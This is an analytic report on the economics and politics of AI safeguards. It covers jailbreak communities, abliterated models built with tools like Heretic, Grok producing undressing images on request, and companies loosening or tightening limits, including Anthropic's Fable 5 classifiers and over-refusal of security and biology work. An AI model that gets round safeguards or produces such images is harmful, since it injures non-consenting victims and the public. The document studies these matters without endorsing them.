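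Someone with a working jailbreak gets the full quality of the best closed model, but has to find a new jailbreak whenever the developer patches the old one. Suppose this takes half an hour, which the user values at $10. Two patches a year then cost the user $20, and monthly patches cost $120. The hobbyist in the earlier example valued the blocked answers at $60 a year and could get them from an unrestricted model for about $35. The hobbyist would therefore use jailbreaks if the developer patched them twice a year, but would switch to the unrestricted model if patches came monthly. Faster patching makes a developer's own service safer, but may push some users towards unrestricted models, which no developer can patch.

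Communities make jailbreaking easier by sharing the work of finding prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, where users voted for prompts that worked and could change their votes when one stopped working. But publishing a jailbreak helps the model's developer find it. Shen and colleagues saw people on Discord ask others not to repost prompts on public sites, and one cluster of prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit. Platforms can also punish users for jailbreaking. PiunikaWeb reports that X was changing its rules to prohibit it at about the time of the Reddit ban.

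None of this applies to a modified open-weight model. The ten-thousandth copy works as well as the first, and the maker loses nothing by publicizing it. If the original developer discovers a problem, it can release a safer version, but people who have the old one can keep using it.

### Why people jailbreak

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's launch. They approached the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each one to suggest others. At least 24 of the 28 were men. The interviewees' jobs ranged from research posts at universities and large technology companies to managing inventory at a marijuana farm.

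Most participants did it for fun, and many were curious about what the models could do. One described a trance of trial and error in which he would spend an hour or two on a question he hadn't planned to explore. Others treated it as a craft, making art with the models or comparing the work to improvised comedy or alchemy. Some did it in protest, including one who wanted to discredit the idea that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had powerful AI under control. A few already tested models for a living, and another hoped to be hired to do it.

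Practical need hardly comes up in these interviews, partly because of how Inie and colleagues designed the study. They excluded ordinary uses of the models and defined the activity as non-malicious, while conceding that nobody was likely to confess a crime to them. People who jailbreak a chatbot to finish an erotic story and never post about it were unlikely to be in the sample.

The interviews are more useful as a caution against inferring demand from the subject of a jailbreak. Participants described games in which they tried to make a model explain how to cook methamphetamine or raise the dead, or recommend cannibalism. Inie and colleagues also discuss HackAPrompt, a worldwide contest in which the goal was nearly always to make a model print the same short boast. Contestants wanted to win and had no use for the boast itself. Researchers produce jailbreaks to measure safeguards, and some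 companies pay "bug bounties", rewards for reporting flaws, so a person can spend days on a jailbreak without wanting the answer.

Economists sometimes estimate a park's value to visitors from the time and money they spend getting there, but the same method would overvalue blocked answers because many jailbreakers enjoy the process itself. Most of the participants outside professional teams spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attempt, and people who like puzzles don't mind spending an afternoon on one. Effort is better evidence of demand when the person would rather have avoided it, as a novelist with a deadline would.

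Counting activity in places known for jailbreaking has a similar problem, because much of that activity may not be jailbreaking. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) includes chats from testing events at the hacker conference DEF CON and from ShareGPT, a website that encouraged people to post their wildest ChatGPT conversations. When the researchers read a sample, they found that in most of the chats people were asking general knowledge questions or seeing what the system could do, rather than attempting jailbreaks.

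### The makers' case and the replies

Eric Hartford, who makes the Dolphin models, asks readers for donations. 404 Media reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has funded uncensored models, on the grounds that people behind open-source projects often lack the money to keep them going. But Hartford's stated reasons for making the models are mostly about principle.

In his May 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*, Hartford thinks OpenAI's alignment is pretty good for general purposes and that a popular public chatbot should resist dangerous questions. But he argues that other models should exist as well.

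#### Whose values

The open models of the time were trained on ChatGPT's answers, so they inherited what Hartford sees as American culture and progressive politics. He wants every country, party and religion to be able to have its own model. His complaint has some independent support. Big Think's *Even AI is self-censoring. Here’s why that matters* reports that the free-speech scholar Jacob Mchangama and his team tried 268 prompts on popular models and found inconsistent standards. In the *Digdeep Podcast* (2026) from MCML, a German machine-learning research center, Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann discuss how governments or companies could use safety mechanisms for censorship.

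Removing refusals doesn't give Muslims or Republicans a model of their own, though. Hartford deleted only the refusals and biased answers he could find, so any political slant in the remaining training examples stayed. A reader commenting on the essay asked how Hartford could identify a biased answer, and whether he would just be adding his own bias. Many limits also have little to do with American culture, since most societies object to bomb attacks and child abuse.

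#### Legitimate uses

Hartford's strongest argument is that refusals block legitimate uses. A novelist may need a villain who commits murder, erotic role-play between adults is legal, and wanting to know how a bomb works is very different from building one. Developers could address much of this by training models to refuse fewer harmless requests, but that doesn't help a writer whose scene the model refuses today. However, a model running on a home computer can't distinguish the novelist from someone planning a murder, and the developer can't see who is using it.

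#### Ownership

Hartford compares a model to his toaster, car and knife, writing, "It's my computer, it should do what I want." Thompson (2023), reporting in the *New York Times* on the free-speech dispute over unrestricted models, quotes him making the same point about "ownership and control". Hartford accepts that users are responsible for what they do with the results.

The argument works well when nobody else is affected. One of Inie and colleagues' participants asked who cares if a private chatbot says something rude to the person who provoked it, but objected to people tricking social media bots into insulting strangers. Owning a car or a knife doesn't give someone the right to hurt others with it either. Before Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, someone there asked for a deepfake of a woman, who had no say in it, and another user supplied one, according to WIRED's *Google's and OpenAI's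 Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*. Both users could at least have lost their accounts, whereas someone using a downloaded model has no account to lose.

The law firm Akerman summarizes a *Financial Times* investigation in which a journalist used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. The modified model produced working malware, and a modified version of Google's Gemma 3 produced child exploitation content and code for stealing credit card details. Hartford could reply that the law punishes dangerous drivers without requiring cars to prevent dangerous driving. That reply is much weaker when the user is anonymous, because punishment depends on catching the offender. Punishment also can't remove an abusive image from every computer that has a copy.

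Hartford also asked GPT-4 to rebut his essay and published the rebuttal, which emphasized the risk of misuse. He found merit on both sides but called his own argument stronger "and, of course, correct".

#### Adding limits later

Hartford's remaining reason is technical. He argues that anyone who wants to build their own limits needs a model without someone else's already in it. Abliteration.ai now sells something close to this, offering unrestricted models and software that enforces a customer's rules. These limits can serve the customer well, but they don't protect anyone else if the customer leaves them off.

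#### Tools, ideas and power

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, whose program Heretic made abliteration easy, gave NPR a broader defense, comparing AI to a search engine and saying criminals use it because it is a tool. Unlike a search engine, some abliterated models respond to a plan to build a bomb with cheerful encouragement, says Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at the research consortium NCITE. He worries that this could draw a lonely person further in. His observation comes from demonstrations, and NPR describes the evidence about real users as anecdotal. One example is a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building.

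Weidmann also objects that very few companies decide what is acceptable, which "creates a stifling intellectual climate". The companies have partly accepted the criticism. heise online's *Model Specs* reports that OpenAI has made "intellectual freedom" an aim of the document that sets out how its models should behave. People can object to who sets the limits and still want limits, as roc (2023) points out in *Much ado about censored*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, which also suggests that government regulation might be better than leaving companies to govern themselves.

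His most serious argument, which he made to NPR, is that existing power structures will become permanent if powerful people have unrestricted models and nobody else does. The premise is partly right, because developers do have versions of their models that don't refuse. OpenAI used one in its tests of gpt-oss. Howard (2023) makes a related argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, that licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power and could undo some of the social gains of the Enlightenment.

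It is less clear whether Heretic narrows that gap. Open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to the International AI Safety Report that NPR cites, but Heretic doesn't give anyone access to the better closed models. Governments and large companies can use Heretic too. It probably helps individuals get around a company's content rules more than it helps them catch up with the company's technology.

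Each side also fears a mistake that nobody can undo. A company can later loosen restrictions that prove too tight, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. Weidmann would answer that a permanent concentration of power is just as irreversible. The recall argument applies more to developers such as Meta or Alibaba than to him, because they have already given up control of the weights by the time anyone runs Heretic. Still, he is making the spread of unrestricted models harder to reverse by working, as he told NPR, to keep his program available if sites such as Hugging Face take abliterated models down.

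### The wider public

Hartford, Weidmann and the people on jailbreak forums care far more about refusals than most users do. The best evidence on everyone else comes from Grosse and Ebert's *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025). In mid-2024 they screened a nearly representative sample of 3,270 British adults, found that 36% used a chatbot at least weekly, and then surveyed 906 of those regular users.

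Of the 834 regular users who answered the question about refusals, 58% said a chatbot had never refused them anything, 22% said it had happened once, and 20% said it had happened several times.

Of the 338 people who met a refusal and said what they did next, 231 (68%) had tried at least once to get the answer anyway. Those 231 are 28% of the 834, or roughly 10% of all British adults if the screening figure holds. In one survey, Grosse and Ebert found more than a quarter as many people who had tried to get past a refusal as Shen and colleagues found sharing jailbreaks across 14 sources in a year.

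The 28% overstates how many people would call themselves jailbreakers, because Grosse and Ebert asked whether people had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had at first intentionally refused. That could include asking again more politely. Jailbreaking may require little skill. Inie and colleagues cite an experiment with 92 people in which users without special training could jailbreak models.

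The motives were more practical than in the interviews. Respondents could choose more than one, and entertainment (121 people), testing the chatbot's limits (129) and getting specific information (120) were about equally common. So about half of those who tried were at least partly after the blocked answer itself. That is roughly 14% of regular users, or 5% of British adults. One respondent was writing a book and wanted a gory scene. Another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

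That sizable minority had a practical reason to want fewer refusals, though perhaps only once or twice. They still might not give up ChatGPT for a weaker model. ChatGPT was by far the most popular chatbot in the sample, used by 93%, and very few people relied on only one service, so many could have taken a refused request to a competitor.

There is little direct polling on whether the public wants chatbots to refuse more or less, and the answer can't be inferred from who has tried to get past a refusal. Many of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed broke safeguards because they worried about what AI could do, and they wanted developers to build better ones.

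## Consumer products that tightened or loosened their limits

When a company changes its product's limits, it finds out whether users will leave over refusals. A survey can't establish that, though it can establish that people tried to get past a refusal. Each change is a natural experiment, an event that researchers didn't arrange but can use to compare behavior before and after. The results are hard to interpret because companies often change several things at once and rarely publish how many customers left. Even so, these changes are more direct evidence than any survey of whether developers loosen their limits when users object.

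### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon, made by the small company Latitude, is a text adventure game in which a language model continues the story in response to what the player types. By 2021 it ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI found that some players were producing sexual content involving children and told Latitude to stop it. Latitude added a filter in late April.

The filter made obvious mistakes, reportedly flagging the phrase "8-year-old laptop". Latitude's staff could also read private stories that the filter flagged. Many players minded that at least as much as the blocking, especially since a security researcher had just found a flaw that exposed their stories. About 31% of the 188,000 adventures in the researcher's sample contained sexually explicit words, so many players had stories they would rather keep private.

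Players canceled subscriptions and posted angry reviews. Some helped start NovelAI, a rival that opened in June 2021 and offered encrypted stories with no filter. Its first models were based on the open-weight GPT-Neo and GPT-J and had at most 6 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3. Its customers were therefore willing to give up considerable quality, which fits the earlier example of the hobbyist better than the novelist.

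That summer, Latitude stopped moderating private stories and said it would try to keep its AI from writing forbidden material instead of suspending the players involved. By the end of the year, it was also moving players off OpenAI's models. It kept its ban on sexual content involving children.

Neither company published figures on how many players switched. NovelAI's promise of privacy and its writing tools may have attracted as many people as its lack of a filter did. The original pressure on Latitude also came from its supplier, OpenAI, which could impose its rules only while Latitude depended on GPT-3. Open-weight models gave Latitude and its competitors an alternative.

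### Replika

Replika is a companion app made by Luka. In early 2023 a subscription cost about $70 a year and let users make their chatbot a romantic partner, a feature that Luka had promoted with suggestive advertisements. That February Italy's data-protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and the lack of age checks. Within days users around the world could no longer engage in erotic role-play with their chatbots.

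Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, presented the change as a safety measure. The timing suggests that the Italian order played some part, though Luka changed the app everywhere, which went much further than Italy required.

Users described the change as a bereavement, and moderators of the main Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March Luka restored the old version, but only for users who had joined before February 1, 2023. A few months later Luka launched Blush, a separate app for practicing dating and romance.

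Luka reportedly had about 250,000 paying customers at the time. At $70 each, they brought in up to $17.5 million a year, and many had paid for a full year of a feature that Luka had just removed. Restoring it for them protected that income without offering erotic role-play to any newcomer, child or adult. Luka therefore gave up little, and the concession is weak evidence of what it would have done for people who merely wanted a more permissive app.

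Some users complained about losing the sexual content, while others said the filter had made a familiar companion cold or forgetful. People tend to object more strongly to losing something than to never having had it, so the outcry probably overstates how much new customers would have paid for the same feature. In 2025 the Italian authority fined Luka €5 million for breaking data-protection law, roughly a third of that year's subscription revenue.

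### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI released version 2.0 of its open-weight image generator, Stable Diffusion, in November 2022, after using an automatic classifier to remove sexual images from the training data. This is a deeper safeguard than a refusal because a model trained on few images of nudity can't draw naked bodies well, whatever the prompt.

The classifier was set so strictly that it also removed many harmless pictures of people, and the new model drew people worse. Stability AI had also replaced the component that interprets prompts with one that had learned much less about individual artists, so prompts asking for a popular illustrator's style stopped working. Users complained about both changes, and many kept using version 1.5, which had come out a month earlier.

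Two weeks later Stability AI released version 2.1, trained further with a looser filter that still removed most explicit images but kept more ordinary ones. Many hobbyists stayed with 1.5 and kept making modified versions of it. They had several reasons, including its ability to imitate artists' styles and its growing collection of add-ons, so their choice doesn't measure demand for nudity.

Of the three early cases, Stable Diffusion comes closest to the performance tax that Leike described, because the safeguard made the product worse at a task that nobody wanted to forbid. Unlike users in the other two cases, Stable Diffusion's users already had the old version on their computers. Replika's users had to persuade Luka to restore theirs.

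### ChatGPT's adult mode

#### From announcement to delay

OpenAI was loosening ChatGPT's rules on sexual content well before it announced an adult mode. In February 2025 it revised its Model Spec to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts, and called the change a move away from "AI paternalism" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). In an interview that August, Sam Altman still said he was proud that OpenAI had not given ChatGPT a "sex bot avatar". He said such features would increase growth or revenue but conflict with the company's long-term goal (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

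Users won a different concession the same month. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and some users said they had lost a friend or a romantic partner. Nolan reports that a petition to keep GPT-4o drew almost 6,000 signatures, and OpenAI restored the model. The signers made up fewer than one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time, although the petition was only part of the protest. Restoring an existing model is also much easier than building a new feature, and it didn't require OpenAI to permit anything it had forbidden.

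In October 2025 Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. He hadn't told employees beforehand, and OpenAI had introduced an advisory council on users' wellbeing only hours earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, a summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Altman reportedly suggested the feature would increase growth and revenue.

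There was some evidence of a market. Nolan cites an estimate from Ark Invest, an investment firm, that AI services for adults had taken 14.5% of a market that OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5% a year earlier. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told her that OpenAI had probably seen "a strong demand signal from users" and might be trying to keep them while drawing others from services such as Replika. O'Brien (2025), in *Dating chatbot expert*, also suggests that money was a motive, and notes that sexual content attracted people to AI tools almost as soon as the boom began in 2022. A leading company was planning to relax a limit because customers wanted it to and competitors already had, which is about as close as the erosion claim comes to a clear example.

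OpenAI first moved the launch of ChatGPT's adult mode from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again without naming a date, saying it was working on higher priorities and that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*.

#### Removing one limit and keeping the rest

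Part of the difficulty was technical. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to make them write it reliably. Models trained on datasets that included sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*. The Decoder adds that OpenAI was struggling to allow erotica while blocking scenes of child abuse or non-consensual sex. OpenAI planned to allow only text at first.

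A hobbyist can remove nearly all of an open-weight model's refusals for a few dollars, but that is a poor guide to how hard it is for a company to relax one rule responsibly. The hobbyist doesn't care which other safeguards are lost. OpenAI found it hard to remove a few refusals because it needed a model that would write an explicit scene between two adults and still refuse if one character turned out to be 15, perhaps forty messages into the conversation.

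#### Telling adults from children

The other difficulty was telling minors from adults. OpenAI planned to estimate each user's age from behavior and ask for proof only in doubtful cases. The Decoder reports that the system at one stage misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, about 12 million of them could have entered the adult mode if they tried. The Next Web instead gives an error rate of about 10% for all users, not just minors. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

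A company can let fewer minors past its age check by misclassifying more adults as teenagers, or the reverse. Suppose a service has 900 adults and 100 minors, and its software lets 12 minors through and treats 50 adults as teenagers. If it required stronger signs of adulthood, it might let through only 3 minors but misclassify 200 adults, who would then have to prove their age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults complaining in early 2026 that ChatGPT had put them under teenagers' limits and that getting out invaded their privacy. Checking everyone's identity would prevent most of these mistakes, but it would put off people who want to keep their use of erotica private.

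#### Who stopped it

OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026, after the company told them it intended to go ahead. They warned of unhealthy emotional dependence, and one said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT. The Next Web reports that OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that the chatbot had contributed to users' deaths, and that it listed them among its main business risks in a document for investors.

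Some employees doubted that adult mode served OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and *OpenAI shelves adult mode chatbot amid ethical concerns, strategic turn* lists staff resignations among the pressures on the company. Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". In late March 2026, OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely, saying it first wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

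The advisers had objected in January without stopping the project, so their opposition alone wasn't decisive. According to The Next Web, the investors' objection may have been decisive. The investors were weighing a small gain in revenue against the risk of a very large loss, like the invented company with a million subscribers. Role-play was also a tiny part of ChatGPT's recorded use.

OpenAI had other reasons to drop the erotic chatbot. It announced the end of its video app Sora in the same week, and *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), by the news agency AFP, describes both decisions as part of an effort to cut side projects. A company short of engineers and computing power might have shelved an unfinished feature even if nobody had objected to its content.

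The adult mode hasn't come back. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), published in September, says it still has no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricts requests for erotic content. OpenAI has since tightened its limits for minors. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that in August the company began moving every user it identifies as under 18 to a version that uses no romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

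ChatGPT users who wanted erotica waited five months after OpenAI promised it, and then OpenAI withdrew the promise. There was no visible exodus when it did. ChatGPT averaged 244.9 million daily mobile users in April 2026, far more than any rival, according to Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead*. A few million departures could go unnoticed in a total that large, but they wouldn't force OpenAI to change course.

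### Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI made permissiveness a selling point. In 2025 it added companions to its chatbot, Grok, including a highly sexualized anime character named Ani, and later added a "Spicy" mode for generating images and video. Grok is also built into Musk's social network, X, where users can ask it to alter photographs posted by other people.

#### The scandal and the limits

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it complied publicly. AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok over eight days. Computer Weekly reports that more than half of the images the group examined showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Some of the people shown were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child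 sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

Users' demand explains why the images spread, but much of the pressure for fewer limits on Grok seems to have come from xAI's owner, Musk, rather than from the market. He had complained about restrictions on Grok's image and video generation at a meeting shortly before, according to a CNN report cited in Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Vergnolle notes that internal documents reportedly show xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and argues that the company removed its guardrails or never built them.

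xAI first restricted image generation to paying customers in the second week of January. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on January 12. On January 14, xAI limited image editing and said it would block pictures of people in skimpy clothing "in jurisdictions where it's illegal". Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) calls the restrictions a rare win for regulators. The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26 (The Herald, *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes*, 2026).

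The restrictions stopped Grok's account on X from producing the images, but Reuters found in February that the separate chatbot still made them on request. Satter, Wang and Dastin concluded in April that the restrictions had slowed the flow of abusive material but not stopped it.

Regulators have been much slower to punish xAI than to put pressure on it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in mid-October, with no findings, and Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. X could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The European Commission hadn't decided its case by December 3, the week an EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect. Vergnolle wonders whether new rules are worth much if the EU doesn't enforce the ones it already had.

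#### Whether permissiveness won users

Grok gained users during the scandal. Its share of the American chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, compared with 1.9% a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm Apptopia in Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). Its share had grown by an average of 1.1 percentage points a month through 2025, so January's gain of 3.8 points was more than three times the usual pace.

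The shares in the Reuters report (ChatGPT 52.9%, Gemini 29.4% and Grok 17.8%) add up to about 100%, so they apparently leave out every other chatbot. Fortune (2026), also using Apptopia data, gives Grok 15.2%, presumably because it includes more competitors. In the Reuters figures, Google's Gemini gained 12 points over the same year without anything like Ani or a Spicy mode. A lack of sexual content therefore can't explain most of ChatGPT's lost share, unless Gemini's new users and Grok's wanted entirely different things.

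The analyst Nate Elliott told Reuters that the biggest reason for Grok's growth was probably promotion on X, which put Grok in its navigation bar and included premium access in some subscriptions. News coverage must also have sent curious people to the app. But the images were clearly popular. An xAI executive said in February that Grok had generated 6 billion images in 30 days, compared with the 1 billion Google had reported for its own tool.

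The growth in new users didn't last. Downloads of the Grok app fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to AppMagic data reported by Social Media Today. The new limits, the paywall xAI put on some image features at the same time, and fading publicity could each have reduced downloads.

Downloads also measure only new users. Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X app data* reports that Grok's average daily use worldwide rose 56% from the last quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, although an unusually large share of users were leaving. By April Grok had 83.5% more mobile users than a year earlier, but Aaj News reports that competitors were growing faster. One was Anthropic's Claude, whose daily web visits rose from 19.8 million to 27.5 million.

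Few of Grok's users pay for it. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, disclosed before its stock-market listing that Grok had about 117 million monthly users and that X and xAI together had 6.3 million paying subscribers, Social Media Today reports. About 4.4 million of those subscribe to X's own premium plans. If the other 1.9 million all pay for Grok, they are 1.6% of its users. In a survey of American consumers and workers in the second quarter of 2026, 0.174% of respondents paid for Grok, according to The Next Web's *Grok’s federal stall is undercutting SpaceX’s IPO growth story*.

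Businesses and government agencies have also been slow to buy Grok. Its reputation for digitally undressing strangers probably discouraged some of them, but business customers may simply have preferred the quality or security of competing products. Several of Grok's leading engineers left in early 2026, and Musk said xAI "was not built right first time around".

The costs are easier to see than the gains. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* notes that SpaceX named the Spicy mode and an "Unhinged" voice mode as risks to its business and warned investors that it could lose access to some markets. SpaceX has set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, according to the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), though that entry is a machine-written summary and some of the money may be for unrelated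 lawsuits. Revenue from X and Grok subscriptions grew by $365 million in 2025. Even if permissiveness had produced all of that growth, which is very unlikely, it would not have covered the reserve.

### Character.AI

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters, and it was popular with teenagers. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. Other families also sued, and in September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and children.

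In late October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. It limited them to two hours of chat a day until then and offered them other features, such as making videos and interactive stories. No company in these cases imposed a blunter restriction, since this one removed the main product for all users under 18, whatever they wanted to talk about.

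Character.AI said at the time that minors were less than 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users, so the ban should have directly removed at most 2 million. The loss may have been larger, because some minors had presumably claimed to be adults and some adults may have left because of age checks. No public figures seem to separate the ban's effect from other changes in the app's usage. Teenagers objected loudly online, as Replika's users had, but the company kept the ban.

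### When users got their way

| Product | Change | Users' reaction | What the company did next | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon | Added a filter | Cancellations and a new rival | Stopped moderating private stories, kept the ban on child sexual content | OpenAI, its supplier |
| Replika | Removed erotic role-play | Grief and anger | Restored it for existing customers | Italian regulator |
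| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Filtered training data | Many kept version 1.5 | Loosened the filter in two weeks | Risk of abusive images |
| ChatGPT | Promised erotica for adults | No visible exodus when it was withdrawn | Shelved it, tightened limits for minors | Investors, staff, lawsuits |
| Grok | Offered few limits on sexual images | A surge in use, then fewer downloads | Added partial limits | Regulators and national bans |
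| Character.AI | Ended open-ended chat for minors | Protests from teenagers | Kept the ban | Lawsuits and regulators |

Users partly succeeded in the first three cases. All three companies were small and depended on the people they had annoyed, who were losing something they already had. Most of those people could also go elsewhere or keep the old version. OpenAI had none of these problems with its adult mode. The customers who wanted it had never had the feature, and hardly any of OpenAI's business depended on them.

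The three companies' retreats mostly lifted limits on harmless requests and gave up little real protection. Latitude and Stability AI mostly reduced their filters' mistakes and intrusions, and Luka let adults resume a legal activity. None of them agreed to permit sexual content involving children. The case of Luka's Replika is less clear, because the old version may have harmed some of the people who were so attached to it.

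Users did not get the looser limits they wanted where the harm reached children or people outside the conversation. Courts and regulators influenced companies long before reaching a decision. Ofcom hasn't fined X, and OpenAI shelved its adult mode while the lawsuits over users' deaths were still undecided. The prospect of a large loss was enough to sway companies, at least those raising money or preparing to sell shares. That pressure may weaken if the investigations end without penalties.

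App stores played little part in these cases. People downloaded Grok 20 million times in January, during the scandal, so Apple and Google evidently kept distributing it. Payment companies have had more influence elsewhere, notably over the model-sharing site Civitai.

These six cases are a small, unrepresentative sample. Journalists cover outcries and scandals, but they usually miss it when a company quietly relaxes a rule or loses 2% of its subscribers to a rival. OpenAI loosened its Model Spec in February 2025, for example, and the change attracted far less attention than the adult mode did. The public record probably makes fights over limits look more common than they are, and gradual changes to limits less common.

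### Weapons and hacking

All six cases mainly involve sexual or romantic content, and only some of their lessons apply to limits on assistance with weapons or cyberattacks. Erotica has a large, legal market of adults who will pay for it. Hardly anyone will cancel a subscription because a chatbot won't explain how to culture a pathogen, and no company wants the few customers who would. Companies should therefore face much less commercial pressure to drop limits on weapons and cyberattacks than they faced in these cases, and the largest company kept its limits even under that greater pressure.

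The opposing pressure might be weaker too. Grok's images appeared in public, with identifiable victims, and governments acted within days. If a model helps someone plan an attack, nobody else sees the conversation, and there may be no victim for months, or ever. A company could let a safeguard against this weaken without provoking an outcry. It would gain little by doing so deliberately, but it might neglect the safeguard to save money or release a product sooner, as Vergnolle suggests xAI did.

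The early cases are more informative about mistakes. The most reasonable complaints from AI Dungeon's players and Stable Diffusion's users were about what the filters blocked by mistake. A filter for biology or hacking will also make mistakes, and the people it blocks will include vaccine researchers and security engineers, whose employers spend far more on AI than someone with a $20 subscription. In hacking especially, a criminal and a company's own security team can make the same request, so a developer may have paying customers with good reasons to want a limit loosened, even though it also protects everyone else.

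## Professional users blocked by safeguards in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, with the strongest safeguards it had ever put on a model. In April, it had limited an earlier model of the same class to a small group of security teams and makers of critical software, through a program called Project Glasswing, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. With Fable 5, Anthropic tried to sell the same level of ability to everyone. Security researchers and biologists complained almost at once that the safeguards blocked legitimate work. Three days after the launch, the US government stepped in because researchers had reported a way around the safeguards.

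### How Fable 5's safeguards worked

On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Members of Project Glasswing got Mythos 5, which didn't have the new limits on hacking. Everyone else got Fable 5, which had safety classifiers for hacking, biology and chemistry, and "distillation" (collecting a model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic argues that this is far better than a refusal, which is true for someone with a simple question but not for a customer who chose Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 couldn't do the job.

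The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they may have constantly interrupted a few customers. Suppose 40 of a service's 1,000 customers work in security and trigger a classifier in every session, while the other 960 never do. If all customers have the same number of sessions, only 4% of sessions are affected, but those 40 customers have in effect bought the weaker model.

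The limits were broadest in biology, where most requests went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's models had beaten specialized software at predicting how a genetic change affects the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic also began keeping all Fable 5 traffic, including business customers', for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

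#### The safety margin

A classifier can't determine who sent a request or why, so Anthropic has to decide how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless, to be surer of catching the harmful ones. It calls these requests a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

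A wider margin blocks many more harmless requests, as an invented example shows. Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 security requests from 0 to 100 for apparent danger, and 20 of them come from attackers. Blocking everything above 70 stops 14 of the attackers' requests and 100 harmless ones. Blocking everything above 40 stops 19 of the attackers' requests and 1,500 harmless ones. The lower threshold therefore blocks 280 more harmless requests for each additional attacker's request it stops. The ratio is this high because attackers are rare, and a better classifier would lower it.

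The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. A prompt that gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only material inside the margin, which is unlikely to be harmful.

After the launch, Anthropic published a list of what the hacking classifiers were meant to block. It covered everything in Anthropic's most dangerous category, such as ransomware and malware development, as well as penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Security professionals do penetration testing and write exploits every day, but Anthropic did not yet have a good way to limit these uses to people it trusted. The classifiers also blocked a large fraction of requests to find flaws that other models can already find, a borderline case. They were meant to allow debugging, secure coding and analyzing logs after an attack.

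### Complaints from security and biology

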